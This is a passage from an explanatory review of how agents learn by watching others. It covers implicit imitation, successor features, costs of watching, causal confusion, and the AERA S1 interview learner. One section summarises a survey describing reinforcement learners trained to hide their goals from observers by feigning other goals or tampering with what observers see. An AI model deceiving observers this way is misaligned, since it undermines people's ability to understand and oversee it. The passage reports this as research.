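The thirsty observer at the gate can use what it learned about the lever without following the hungry demonstrator to the food. How the lever works and where the water is don't depend on either agent's goal, so these facts still hold when the goal changes. The demonstrator's ranking of outcomes doesn't apply to the observer, nor do choices that depended on that ranking, such as turning left towards the food after going through the gate.

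The observer sees some facts directly, such as the gate opening, but has to infer others from the demonstrator's choices, which requires knowing what the demonstrator wants. If the demonstrator goes behind a wall and stays there, it has probably found food if it was hungry, or water if it was thirsty. Participants in the slot-machine experiment had to make similar inferences, because they knew the other agents' tastes but never saw which food came out. Collette and colleagues compared several explanations of the participants' choices. One was that participants copied the values the agent placed on the machines, and reversed them if the agent had opposite tastes. Reversing the values would swap the best and worst machines but leave the middle one unchanged, yet participants chose the middle machine less often after watching the agent with opposite tastes. A model in which participants first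 worked out which foods each machine probably gave, and then applied their own tastes, fitted almost everyone's choices better.

### Implicit imitation

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2003) designed a reinforcement learner that learns facts from a demonstrator but ignores its goal. The learner sees the sequence of situations the demonstrator passes through, but not the demonstrator's actions or rewards. The learner knows how much reward it would get in each situation, but doesn't yet know what its own actions do.

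The learner starts by counting. If the gate was open a moment later every time the demonstrator stood at the closed gate, it estimates the probability of that change as 1. It then adds this estimate to the calculation that a model-based reinforcement learner uses to value a situation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × max { maxₐ Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t), Σₜ P_d(t | s) V(t) }

Here R(s) is the observer's own reward in situation s, γ is the discount for one step of delay, and t runs over the situations that could come next. The first term in the braces, which is the only one an ordinary learner has, is the average value of what follows the observer's best action a, calculated with its own estimates P. The second term is the average value of what follows the demonstrator's move, calculated with the estimates P_d from watching.

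Suppose an open gate is worth 1 to the thirsty observer, which knows it can walk from there to the water. A closed gate starts with a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. The observer has never touched the lever, so its own model gives every action a one-in-ten chance of opening the gate. The first term then makes a closed gate worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, and the second makes it worth 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9. The observer uses the larger value, so it moves toward the gate. The demonstrator's walk to the food adds no value, because the observer's own reward for being at the food is 0.

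The second term is valid if the observer can do whatever the demonstrator did. The demonstrator's unseen action is then one of the observer's own, so the term becomes redundant once the observer knows its actions well. Early on, it usually rests on more data than the first term, because the demonstrator tends to repeat one action in each situation while the observer spreads its attempts over all its actions. The estimate may be poor in situations the demonstrator seldom reached, so the observer subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from both terms before deciding which to use.

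The observer must still discover which action opens the gate. It tries the action whose results, as far as it knows, are most like the change it saw, and it sometimes acts at random in case that guess is wrong.

In a maze with a 133-step solution, a learner that watched an expert with the same goal needed about 20,000 steps to find its way reliably, while one without an expert needed about 200,000. In another maze, an observer learned from a demonstrator with a different goal, which used a shortcut that neither began at the observer's starting point nor ended at its goal. A wrong step in the shortcut sent an agent back to the start, so learners without a demonstrator settled for a longer route. The observer found the longer route too, but then switched to the shortcut and reached its goal almost twice as often. If the demonstrator had gone through the shortcut the other way, the observer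 would have learned nothing useful unless it already knew that moves could be reversed.

The method can do harm when the two agents have different abilities. Price and Boutilier gave one observer diagonal moves in place of the demonstrator's moves east and west. The second term still included a value that the observer had no action to obtain, so the observer kept returning to the same places and did worse than a learner with no demonstrator. Their remedy is a statistical test that drops the second term for a situation once the observer has enough experience to conclude that none of its actions has the demonstrator's effect there. Before dropping the term, the observer can also search for a short detour that rejoins the demonstrator's path. In a test where agents had to cross a river that carried a penalty, the observer with this search found a way over, whereas the learner without a demonstrator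 reached the goal in only one of ten runs.

Outside a simulation, it is a strong assumption that an agent knows its own rewards in advance. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) shows one way to relax it. Each agent learns a model of its own rewards from experience, then applies the model to what it sees happen to others to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. The paper uses this estimate to support cooperation between agents, but a thirsty observer could also use it to recognise that the demonstrator's meal would give it no reward.

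### Successor features

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, separate the world from the goal in a different way. They describe each step by a list of features φ, for example how much food and how much water it brings. An agent's preferences are a list of weights w, one for each feature, and its reward is the weighted sum φ · w. The successor features ψ of an action are the totals of each feature that an agent can expect if it takes the action and then carries on as usual, with later steps discounted:

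ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

value of the action = ψ(s, a) · w

An observer can therefore take the successor features of somebody else's behaviour and multiply them by its own weights. For pressing the lever, with γ = 0.9, three demonstrators would give these figures:

| What the demonstrator does after pressing | Food | Water | Value to a thirsty observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats and leaves | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
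| Eats, then drinks | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Goes straight to the water | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The top row shows a weakness of successor features. They summarise where a whole course of behaviour leads, so a demonstrator that only ever eats makes the lever look worthless to a thirsty observer. With implicit imitation, the observer would still have learned that the gate opens. Consistent with this, Filos and colleagues prove that the guarantee on how well an observer does with borrowed successor features gets weaker the further its preferences are from those of the most similar demonstrator.

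The learner must infer the features, the successor features and the weights from behaviour, without reward labels. Unlike Price and Boutilier's observer, it sees the demonstrators' actions and knows which agent took each one. For each demonstrator, it looks for successor features and weights that give the actions taken high values. It then recovers the features at each step by subtracting the next step's discounted successor features from the current ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, if pressing the lever leads to 0.9 units of food in total and the next step leads to 1, the press itself brought 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. All the demonstrators share one set of features because they act in the same world.

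The learner finds its own weights by acting and comparing the features with the rewards it receives. In each situation, it then uses these weights to calculate the value of each action from its own successor features and from each demonstrator's, and chooses the action with the highest value.

Filos and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator. When the other cars had the same objective as the learner, plain imitation learned fastest and their method came close. When the other cars stood still, imitation failed and their method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method clearly beat both when the other drivers had their own preferences about speed, lane and distance, the case closest to real traffic. Each result is an average of only three runs.

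In a game with coloured coins, the learned features corresponded to the colours, though nobody had labelled them. When the researchers changed which colours were worth collecting or avoiding, the learner needed one practice episode to reach the top score on all four versions of the task. After one episode, an imitation method still failed three of them, but after 100 episodes it had mastered all four. Without any practice, the learner scored only 0.2 out of 1 on two versions and below zero on another.

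Acting for itself also made the learner better at predicting others. At a simulated roundabout, it predicted about 95% of the other drivers' moves, while a program that only copied predicted a little over 80%. The learner's own driving had improved its estimate of the features that all the drivers shared.

### When is it worth watching?

Watching takes time, and a demonstrator with a different goal may never do anything useful to the observer. According to *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), most studies of social learning gave all the agents the same goal, so this problem rarely arose. Ying and colleagues designed a game that poses this problem.

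The player has to reach a particular treasure chest on a grid. Coloured barriers block some chests, and to pass one the player needs an amulet of the same colour. There are several wizards of that colour, but only one has the amulet. On each turn the player either moves or watches a computer-controlled character take one step. The character may be heading for a different chest, perhaps one with no barrier, and nothing it does changes the game for the player. The player loses 3 points for moving, 5 for asking a wizard and 1 for watching. Points left over count towards a bonus of up to $2.

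The researchers' model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

cost of watching = Σ p × (watching steps needed × 1 point + cost of the plan afterwards)

The sum runs over everything the character might want and believe, and p is the probability of each possibility, which the model gets by inverse planning. As a made-up example, suppose that searching alone would cost the player 50 points and each step of watching costs one point. There is a 60% chance that the character needs the same amulet, in which case eight steps of watching will reveal the right wizard and cut the player's remaining cost to 30. There is a 40% chance that the character is going elsewhere, which three steps will reveal, leaving the player's remaining cost at 50. Watching then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 38 + 0.4 × 53 = 44 points, which is less than 50, so the player should watch one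 step and recalculate. If that step lowered the 60% to 10% and nothing else changed, the expected cost would be 51.5 points and the player should stop watching.

Ying and colleagues recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed data from 298. The first experiment had one chest and one expert character, which knew where the amulet was. The second added two chests, so players no longer knew which chest the expert wanted. The third added another expert. In the fourth, one of the two characters was a novice that didn't know which wizard to ask, and the researchers told players which character was the novice.

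They compared the full model with three weakened versions. One weighed costs without reasoning about the character's goal, another reasoned about goals without weighing costs, and the last did neither. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and how long people watched:

| Experiment and character watched | Full model | Costs only | Goals only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
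| 1: the expert | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2: the expert | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 3: first expert | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 3: second expert | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 4: the expert | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4: the novice | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.41 |

The researchers fixed all the model's settings beforehand, so its fit didn't come from tuning. The goals-only version kept watching when searching would have used fewer points. The costs-only version decided just once, at the start, whether to watch until the character reached a wizard, so it couldn't stop early when the character turned out to be going somewhere else. All four models were about equally good at predicting the total points people spent, so the evidence for the full model comes from how long people watched.

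People watched more than even the full model predicted, and they sometimes checked on a character the model predicted they would ignore. They may have been curious, or unsure of their guesses about the characters. The model also starts afresh on every map, whereas people outside the laboratory remember who was worth watching.

### Whom do people choose to watch?

In theory, an observer can gain from watching someone erratic, who tries many options and suffers the bad results. Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025), in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, expected people to prefer such partners. Their 55 participants watched two partners choose repeatedly among three options that gave rewards with different probabilities. One partner soon settled on the best option and the other chose more randomly. Participants picked one partner to learn from, then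 made their own choices while seeing the partner's results but not their own.

Most participants chose the consistent partner over the erratic one. The consistent partner also earned more, and in a further analysis its success predicted people's choice better than its predictability did. The amount of information a partner's exploration provided had no reliable effect. Participants who preferred consistent partners relied more on copying, and those who watched both kinds of partner at different times copied the erratic one less.

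All the agents in that experiment shared a goal, so it made sense to copy a successful partner. An observer with a different goal has more reason to prefer a demonstrator that wanders. A demonstrator that always goes straight to the food will never show a thirsty observer the way to the water, but an erratic one might come across it by chance. Price and Boutilier noticed something similar in their mazes, where moderately random demonstrators gave broader guidance because they visited more places.

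People can evidently learn from others whose interests only partly match their own. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues gave participants payoffs that were correlated with, but not identical to, those of the people they watched. In a follow-up, Witt and colleagues found that watching others partly replaced people's own deliberate exploration. Participants treated other people's choices as hints about where to look.

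Past rewards may explain why bees copy one another's choice of flower, and they also affect whom people follow. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments, with 1,941 people, that tested whether people learn the value of following the majority in the same way as they learn the value of a colour. In the first experiment, participants chose between two options while seeing what others had chosen. The majority was usually right for one group and usually wrong for the other. When the researchers then introduced two new options, 92% of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the second.

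The habit carried over to a different task, in which people estimated the number of items on a screen. Those who had learned that others were usually right moved their own estimates further towards a stranger's.

### Mistaken, incompetent and deceptive demonstrators

A demonstrator with a false belief misleads an observer only about what the observer infers from the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator presses a lever to reach water that isn't there, the observer can still learn that the lever opens a gate. Implicit imitation uses only such visible changes, so it tolerates mistaken demonstrators better than a method that infers facts from their choices.

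Incompetence is more of a problem, because an unskilled demonstrator may produce few useful events to observe. In *Learning auditory discriminations from observation is efficient but less robust*, birds had to learn which sounds came before an unpleasant puff of air so that they could escape it. Birds that had watched skilled performers needed a median of 900 trials to learn the task, while five birds that had watched unskilled performers needed 6,700. The unskilled performers escaped on about 46% of the trials with a puff and 40% of those without, so their behaviour gave almost no information about which sounds came before a puff.

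An observer can still learn from a novice if it knows that the agent is a novice. In the treasure game, a novice that leaves one wizard and walks to the next shows that the first had no amulet. Players watched the novice when there were few wizards and the novice stood near one, because a single visit then revealed a lot about where the amulet was. When there were many wizards, they went back to watching the expert.

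An observer can also learn from an agent that consistently misleads it, by doing the opposite of what the agent suggests. Pärnamets and Olsson (2020), in *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning*, showed people a partner's face while they chose between options that might give them an electric shock. Some partners tended to look at the harmful option, while others looked at random, so their gaze was uninformative. The model that best explained people's choices learned separately how safe each option was and how reliable each partner was. Participants could then apply what they knew about a partner to options they had never tried.

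Deception is harder to correct for, because a deceiver can choose when to mislead. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes reinforcement learners trained to hide their goals from an observer. Some prefer actions that would serve several goals equally well, which leaves the observer uncertain. Others act as if they had a different goal, often giving up some reward at first to be convincing. For example, a hungry deceiver at the gate might walk to the water before turning to the food.

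This would fool an observer that wanted to know the deceiver's goal, but it would show a thirsty observer the route it needs. To mislead the thirsty observer as well, the deceiver would have to tamper with what that observer sees happen. It might press the lever in plain view while its foot presses a hidden switch that actually opens the gate. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the lever opens the gate, even though every step it saw really happened.

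## Why must the observer test what it has learned by watching?

The observer has to test a rule because the demonstrator may have chosen its action using information that the observer lacks. If so, the success rate it saw while watching may not hold when the observer chooses the action itself.

### Two levers

Suppose the gate has two levers, and every morning someone connects one of them at random. The demonstrator knows which lever is connected and always presses that one, but the observer doesn't know. Over ten days, the observer sees the demonstrator press each lever five times, and the gate opens every time. When the observer then picks a lever at random, the gate opens only about half the time.

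The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes these two success rates. P(Y | X) is the probability of outcome Y when X happens. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when an agent intervenes to make X happen, regardless of what would normally lead to X. For the left lever, P(gate opens | press) is 1 and P(gate opens | do(press)) is 1/2.

Ortega shows where the difference comes from. Let θ stand for the hidden fact that guides the demonstrator, which here is the identity of the live lever:

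P(y | x) = Σ P(θ) × P(y | x, θ) × R(x, θ)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(θ) × P(y | x, θ)

R(x, θ) = P(x, θ) / (P(x) × P(θ))

The sums run over the possible values of θ, the hidden fact, and R measures how closely the demonstrator's action follows it. The demonstrator presses the left lever only when it is live, so for a left press R is 2 if the left lever is live and 0 if the right one is. The upper formula gives 0.5 × 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 1. An observer that doesn't know θ can't make its action follow θ, so the middle formula omits R and gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. More demonstrations would not change either result.

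A NARS program that has replaced the demonstrator with a variable can be slow to learn that its own presses succeed less often, because it counts both its own presses and the demonstrator's as evidence for the same rule. Suppose each press counts as one unit of evidence. The program watches the demonstrator succeed five times with the left lever, then presses that lever ten times itself and succeeds five times. The rule's frequency falls from 1 to 10/15, or 0.67. If the program keeps succeeding half the time, it needs about 45 presses of its own in total to bring the frequency down to 0.55. A separate rule about its own presses would have had a frequency of 0.5 after the first ten.

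### When copying is safe

If the observer can see what guides the demonstrator, it can safely copy. Suppose a lamp lights up above the live lever. The observer can learn to press the lever under the lamp, and this will work as well for the observer as it did for the demonstrator. In Ortega's notation, C is the visible context, and if C settles the value of θ then

P(Y | X, C) = P(Y | do(X), C)

Ortega notes that research on imitation learning usually assumes this. The assumption holds when the demonstrator's best action depends only on a situation that everyone can see, but it often fails when the demonstrator acts on its own beliefs, because the observer can't see them.

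A teacher who stays with the learner can help it avoid this problem. The learner presses a lever and sees what happens, and then the teacher tells it which lever would have been best. The learner finds out what its actions do from its own presses and what a good choice looks like from the teacher's comments, and it has to keep the two separate.

An observer that has only recordings must come up with its own explanation for the demonstrator's choices. A good explanation here would be that the demonstrator knows which lever is live, since this gives the observer a reason to look for a sign on the levers or to wait until the demonstrator has pressed one. But the observer can't be sure of this explanation without acting.

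### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A program can make a worse error if it learns to predict a demonstrator and then acts by doing whatever it predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with a prize hidden in one of two boxes, but the same error can occur with the levers. While the program only watches, it can rightly infer from the demonstrator's press of the left lever that the left lever is live. When it has to act, it doesn't know which lever is live, so it picks one at random, say the left. If it then applies the same inference to its own press, it concludes that the left lever is live, and it would have been just as sure of the right lever had it pressed that one. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, the program should treat its own action as an intervention, which is no evidence about which lever is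 live, and learn only from what happens next.

The error can outlast repeated failures. In a test with five slot-machine arms, the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator starts with no preference, tries an arm and gets nothing. The failure makes this arm three times less likely to be the best, relative to any other arm, so its probability should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. But if the imitator counts its own choice as a demonstrator's choice, it also treats the arm as six times more likely to be the best, and the probability rises to 0.33.

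Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of imitator. The deluded imitator ended up choosing a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of them, it chose the same wrong arm 19 times and was rewarded only five times in all. The imitator that learned only from outcomes tried more arms early on and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of every run.

A program can learn to avoid the error if the demonstrator is available during training. The program acts, the demonstrator says what it would have done in the same position, and training continues from the program's own action. This isn't possible with recordings. If the program presses right where the recorded demonstrator pressed left, the recording can't show what would have followed. Another recording may begin with a right press, but it comes from a day when the right lever was live, so even having every possible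 recording wouldn't solve the problem. In practice, the error does little damage when the surroundings quickly reveal the hidden fact.

### Braking because the brake light is on

An observer can also see everything the demonstrator sees and still misjudge which part of it mattered. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking go together in the recordings, so the network can fit them well by braking when the light is on. This fails when the network drives, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and so drives better even though it has less information.

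The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving simulation by Dequan Wang's group. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from demonstrations, and one of them also received the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
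| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network given the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better but drove much worse. This is probably because the path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of the difference in driving is uncertain.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any selection of its inputs, then tested which selection worked. In two simulated control tasks this took tens of practice runs. The tests did use reward, though, since the program compared selections by the total score of each run. It could instead ask the demonstrator what to do in chosen situations, which helped in the two control tasks but not in the video games they tried.

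Later work has mostly addressed particular forms of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with learners that repeat the previous action, without requiring the learner to act during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading inputs by choosing the system's starting state, without rewards or questions to the demonstrator, and apply this to two simple simulated systems. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Some current robot models, for example, tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The general remedy is still to keep asking the demonstrator during practice, which is expensive.

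Not everyone accepts the causal explanation. Some argue instead that a learner's small mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger mistakes. Either way, a learner can predict recordings almost perfectly and still act badly.

### How NARS and AERA test their rules

A rule that NARS derives from watching is a guess. ONA, an implementation of NARS, tests the rule by acting on it if the expectation of success exceeds a set threshold. If the predicted outcome doesn't follow, the rule loses support.

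ONA also sometimes replaces its chosen action with a random one, which Hammer calls motor babbling. In his game experiments the rate was 20% or 30%. A program with no rules needs this, because otherwise it would never act and so never learn what its actions do. ONA babbles less as it grows more confident of reaching its goal, with no fixed timetable. An observer that has already learned rules by watching should therefore babble less than a beginner, which saves effort if the rules are right. But if the rules come from a demonstrator with hidden knowledge, the observer is overconfident when it most needs to experiment. Random presses would help because they can't depend on which lever is live, so their results estimate P(Y | do(X)) directly.

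In this scheme, the program doesn't choose tests based on what it would learn from them. In the earlier example, the demonstrator always scratched its ear before pressing the lever. If the observer presses the lever without scratching and the gate opens, it has reached its goal. It then has no reason to try scratching alone, which is the only test that would count against the rule that scratching opens the gate.

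AERA's published example comes closer to a deliberate experiment. In OpenAERA's *Hand-Grab-Sphere-Reasoning*, a simulated hand can move along a line, grab and release. It starts at position 25 holding a cube, and its goal is to bring a sphere from position 0 to position 15. In the learning version of the task, things go as follows:

1. The hand carries the cube to the sphere, lets go of the cube there and tries to grab the sphere. The grasp fails, although AERA's model of grabbing predicted that it would work.
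2. AERA guesses at conditions under which that model fails, such as two objects being in the same place.
3. It sets its goal aside and repeatedly releases and grabs, which eliminates wrong guesses about what a successful grasp requires.
4. It adopts a new model of grabbing with different conditions and takes up its goal again.
5. It makes a new plan. After a reset, the hand drops the cube first, moves to the sphere in two steps because it can travel at most 20 at a time, grabs the sphere and takes it to position 15.

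Besides lowering its confidence in its grabbing model, AERA keeps the model and works out when it applies. An observer at the two levers would have to do the same. AERA had few explanations to consider because the programmers supplied the commands, the goal and basic causal models such as "grabbing an object attaches it to the hand". It also didn't watch anybody in this example. The failed prediction came from a model it had been given, though a model learned from a demonstrator could fail in the same way.

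### Which tests are worth making?

A test is worth making when its result could change what the observer does and the test is less trouble than a mistake would probably cause. An observer that isn't sure whether the ear-scratching helps open the gate could test it, or could scratch its ear every time. Scratching takes almost no effort, so copying it is reasonable. If the extra step were a walk around the building, it would be worth leaving it out once to see whether the gate still opened.

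In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue that acting makes causal learning much simpler than relying on observation alone, and that people routinely learn this way. They describe a strategy of listing possible explanations, then choosing the action most likely to tell them apart. In the lever example, one press shows which lever is live that day, because if the gate stays shut, the other lever is the live one.

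When interventions are slow or risky, people can imagine them instead. This works only as far as they already understand the mechanism, so imagining can't show them which lever somebody connected this morning, though looking might. Suppose that pressing the dead lever jams the gate for an hour. Choosing a lever at random then causes an average delay of 30 minutes, so it is worth taking five minutes to follow the cable from the gate and see where it leads.

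*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves that checking a background fact can spare an observer an arbitrarily large experiment. For any number of variables, there are cases in which two explanations fit the same history and the only experiment that can tell them apart is one that sets all those variables at once. But the explanations differ in a single background fact, so verifying it rules one of them out without any intervention. For example, an observer might be able to learn which of two wiring diagrams is right by opening the box instead of holding ten switches in position.

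### Learning from someone else's experiments

The observer doesn't always have to make the intervention itself. In *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds* (Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik, 2015), 32 two-year-olds watched an adult put two objects on a box in turn. One object released a marble from a machine 30 cm away on four of six tries, and the other on two of six. The children had not handled either object, and the adult never described what caused what. Given the choice, 23 of the 32 put the more effective object on the box first.

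The children might simply have preferred the object that had produced more marbles, so Waismeyer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 32 other children. Both objects now produced four marbles, one in six tries and the other in twelve, and 22 of the children chose the more reliable object. The researchers acknowledge that these children may still have been avoiding the object that had failed more often. In an earlier study by the same researchers, one object always worked and the other never did. Two-year-olds picked the working object and looked towards the machine before anything came out.

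Watching was a good substitute for intervening here because the adult followed a schedule. She used both objects regardless of whether a placement would succeed, so hidden knowledge didn't affect her choice and P(Y | X) equalled P(Y | do(X)). If she had known which placements would succeed and made only those, both objects would have seemed to work every time.

Two-year-olds seem to need to see someone intervene before they try it themselves, at least with physical events. Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012), in *Giving the Giggles*, confirmed that when children of this age see one physical event regularly precede another, with nobody causing the first, they don't produce the first event to get the second. They did when the outcome was psychological.

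Some skilled animals also struggle to produce a new action from a cause they have observed. *Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with two-year-olds and New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. Each child or crow accidentally knocked a block off a ledge while reaching for something attached to it. The block fell on a platform, which turned and released a prize. The researchers then left the block on the table. Of 22 children, 16 picked it up and dropped it through the right hole, but none of the five crows did in 100 attempts each. Three other crows learned the movement through step-by-step training with food, so crows are physically capable of it.

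A learner can pick up how to experiment by watching an expert do it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a neural network purely to copy an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new set of causal links. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one particular variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network on systems where E depended most strongly on D. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of them based on correlations.

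The network still had to intervene during the test, because watching the new system was not enough. Demonstrations had taught it how to experiment, and it used its own experiments to learn how the new system worked. In a harder task with coloured shapes, it also needed to predict verbal explanations during training, such as which feature an experiment had shown to matter. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could also learn an experimenting strategy from four examples and apply it to a feature that had not mattered in any of them, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. All the causal systems were small. Lampinen and colleagues expect learners that also practise will usually do better.

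These demonstrations were safe to copy because the expert began without knowing the links, and the network saw everything the expert learned that guided its later choices. The demonstrator at the two levers already knows which lever is live, so it never shows how to find out.

Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that observation alone cannot guarantee competence under intervention, however much data a learner has. The proof, which goes back to Pearl, relies on the fact that different causal arrangements can produce exactly the same observations yet respond differently to an intervention. For example, a gate may open on a timer, and a demonstrator who knows the timetable may habitually press a useless lever just beforehand. Recordings of this gate look the same as recordings of a gate with a working lever. To be right about both gates, a method that used only the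 recordings would have to predict from the same data that pressing the lever opens the gate and that it does nothing.

The argument is sound, and it doesn't conflict with the results from toddlers and networks. It applies to a learner with no causal assumptions, whereas a child who sees an adult try two objects can treat the adult's actions as interventions. Lampinen and colleagues similarly point out that the data in scientific papers come from experiments, even if the reader did not perform them. Watching can't establish that the demonstrator's choices were independent of every hidden factor, and an observer that assumes so may be wrong. With the two levers, it can expect to discover the mistake by about its second press.

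## Has a reasoning system learned a whole task by watching?

An agent called S1, built on AERA, watched two people hold mock television interviews for about 20 hours and could then take over either role. This is much closer to a whole task than the NARS examples, where a program learned single rules or stopped after deriving a goal. But the researchers told S1 what each role was meant to achieve, and the two people it watched were its developers.

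S1 came out of HUMANOBS, a project the European Union funded from 2009 to 2012. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, HUMANOBS aimed to build a virtual host that could run a ten-minute television programme about as well as an average human host, after learning by observing and imitating people. S1's interviews were more limited. They used a vocabulary of about 100 words and covered only recycling.

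### Models that run forwards and backwards

Most of AERA's knowledge consists of small models, which Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe as pairs of patterns, the first of which leads to the second. A thesis from the same project, La Tona, in *An Architecture for Observational Learning*, contains one that is easy to put into words:

after the word "grasp": the goal of grasping the object → the interviewer says "thank you"

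AERA can run this model forwards to predict thanks, or backwards from the goal of being thanked to produce the subgoal of grasping the object. Other models lead from that subgoal to commands for moving and closing the hand. Each prediction has a time interval, and AERA counts the prediction as failed if nothing has matched it by the end of that interval.

AERA builds new models when a goal succeeds unexpectedly or a prediction fails. For every goal and prediction, it collects events until the deadline. If someone says "thank you" and no model predicted it, AERA makes that event the second half of a new model. It discards the events that existing models already use, tries each remaining event as the first half, and replaces particular values with variables. When a prediction fails, AERA uses a similar process to find a condition under which the old model should not be used.

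Like temporal induction in NARS, this is guesswork based on the order of events. ONA makes such guesses about any events close together in time, while AERA makes them only about events that relate to a goal or contradict a prediction. AERA's restriction avoids many useless rules, but it also means that an observer with no goal or prediction about a gate would learn nothing from seeing it open.

AERA then scores each model by its record:

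reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model's score in AERA equals frequency times confidence in NARS. A model that has been right once scores 0.5, and one that has been right nine times out of ten scores 0.82. AERA multiplies the scores of models in a chain, so three models at 0.82 give a prediction with a likelihood of 0.55.

If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA stops using its predictions but keeps checking them, so the model can recover. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model. AERA decides whether to stop using a model's predictions with a version of the reliability score that assumes a fixed number of observations. This keeps strong models from becoming too hard to change, as strong rules can in NARS.

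AERA also has to learn when a model applies. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to reach Reykjavik University and which starts with a model in which any bus goes there. Two yellow buses on line 19, with different licence plates, go there. AERA keeps their common features and replaces the plate with a variable, giving the condition "yellow, line 19, any plate". Yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 go elsewhere, so AERA learns that the model fails under the condition "yellow, any line, any plate", except on line 19. This resembles anti-unification, but AERA uses it to restrict a model that was too general at the start.

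### Two kinds of interview

The two people saw each other on screens as avatars sitting at a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, a speech recogniser supplied words with their times, and another program supplied pitch and pauses, so S1 did not have to interpret camera images. When S1 performed, it controlled one of the avatars, so it had the same kind of body as the person it had watched. It also already had models of how its commands moved the hand. The correspondence problem therefore hardly arose.

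In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres around the table, and the interviewee obeyed without speaking. S1 learned that an object can be moved by grabbing it and moving the hand, or by asking the other person to move it. It also learned to point when saying "there". S1 took "it" to mean the object that mattered most to its current goals, such as a cube it had to pick up before placing it somewhere.

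In the second experiment, the interviewer asked about the materials of six objects, including a glass bottle and a newspaper, and about the cost and benefits of recycling them. The people improvised within a set range of behaviour, and S1 received no grammar. In both experiments it watched until it could accurately predict all the main types of event. The figures come from the technical report and from a 2014 conference paper, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*:

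| | Moving objects | Talking about recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Length of test recordings | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found in S1's behaviour | 0 | 0 |

The technical report gives a longer time for the second set of recordings, "tens of minutes each". According to Nivel and colleagues, the watching time rose from minutes to hours because the sentences could vary far more than all the behaviour in the first experiment.

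As interviewer, S1 asked its questions in a sensible order and completed the interview. As interviewee, its answers fitted the questions. In both roles it pointed at or picked up the object under discussion. It took turns slightly more slowly than the people did.

The researchers inspected the videos for errors and used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method that finds events recurring in the same order at similar intervals. The most frequent pattern was a question followed by an answer, with similar timing whether two people were talking or S1 took either role. One arrangement of 49 events occurred in all three conditions and covered 77% of their combined time. But the people's conversations contained somewhat more complex patterns, because S1 had a smaller repertoire.

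The pattern analysis is good evidence that S1 had learned the rhythm of an interview. The evidence that its answers were correct is the researchers' own inspection. They report no test with a question that nobody had answered during the demonstrations, so S1 may have learned which answers go with which questions and objects without being able to work out a new one.

### Interrupting a guest who talks too long

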